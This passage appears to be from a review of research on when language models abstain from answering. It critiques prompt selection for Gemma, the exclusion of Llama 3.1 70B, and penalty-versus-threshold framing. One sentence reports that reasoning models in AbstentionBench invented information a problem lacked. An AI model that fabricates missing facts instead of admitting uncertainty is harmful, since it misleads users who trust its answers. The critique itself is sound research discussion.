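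Choosing a prompt this way makes sense for studying how Gemma abstains when it does, but it doesn't show how well Gemma would follow a threshold written by an ordinary user. The failure of the original wording suggests that Gemma would often follow one badly. The researchers also left Llama 3.1 70B out of their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions when free to do so. Their conclusion that confidence guides abstention therefore leaves out the model whose behaviour most needed explaining and covers only models that abstain fairly often.

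Stating a penalty may work less well than stating a threshold, because the model has to work out the threshold from the penalty. In Kim and Jung's tests, changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

All the models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments had to reply with a single number, without reasoning first. Reasoning might help a model detect its uncertainty and apply the rule, but it might also lead the model to an unsupported answer, as when reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* invented the information that a problem lacked.
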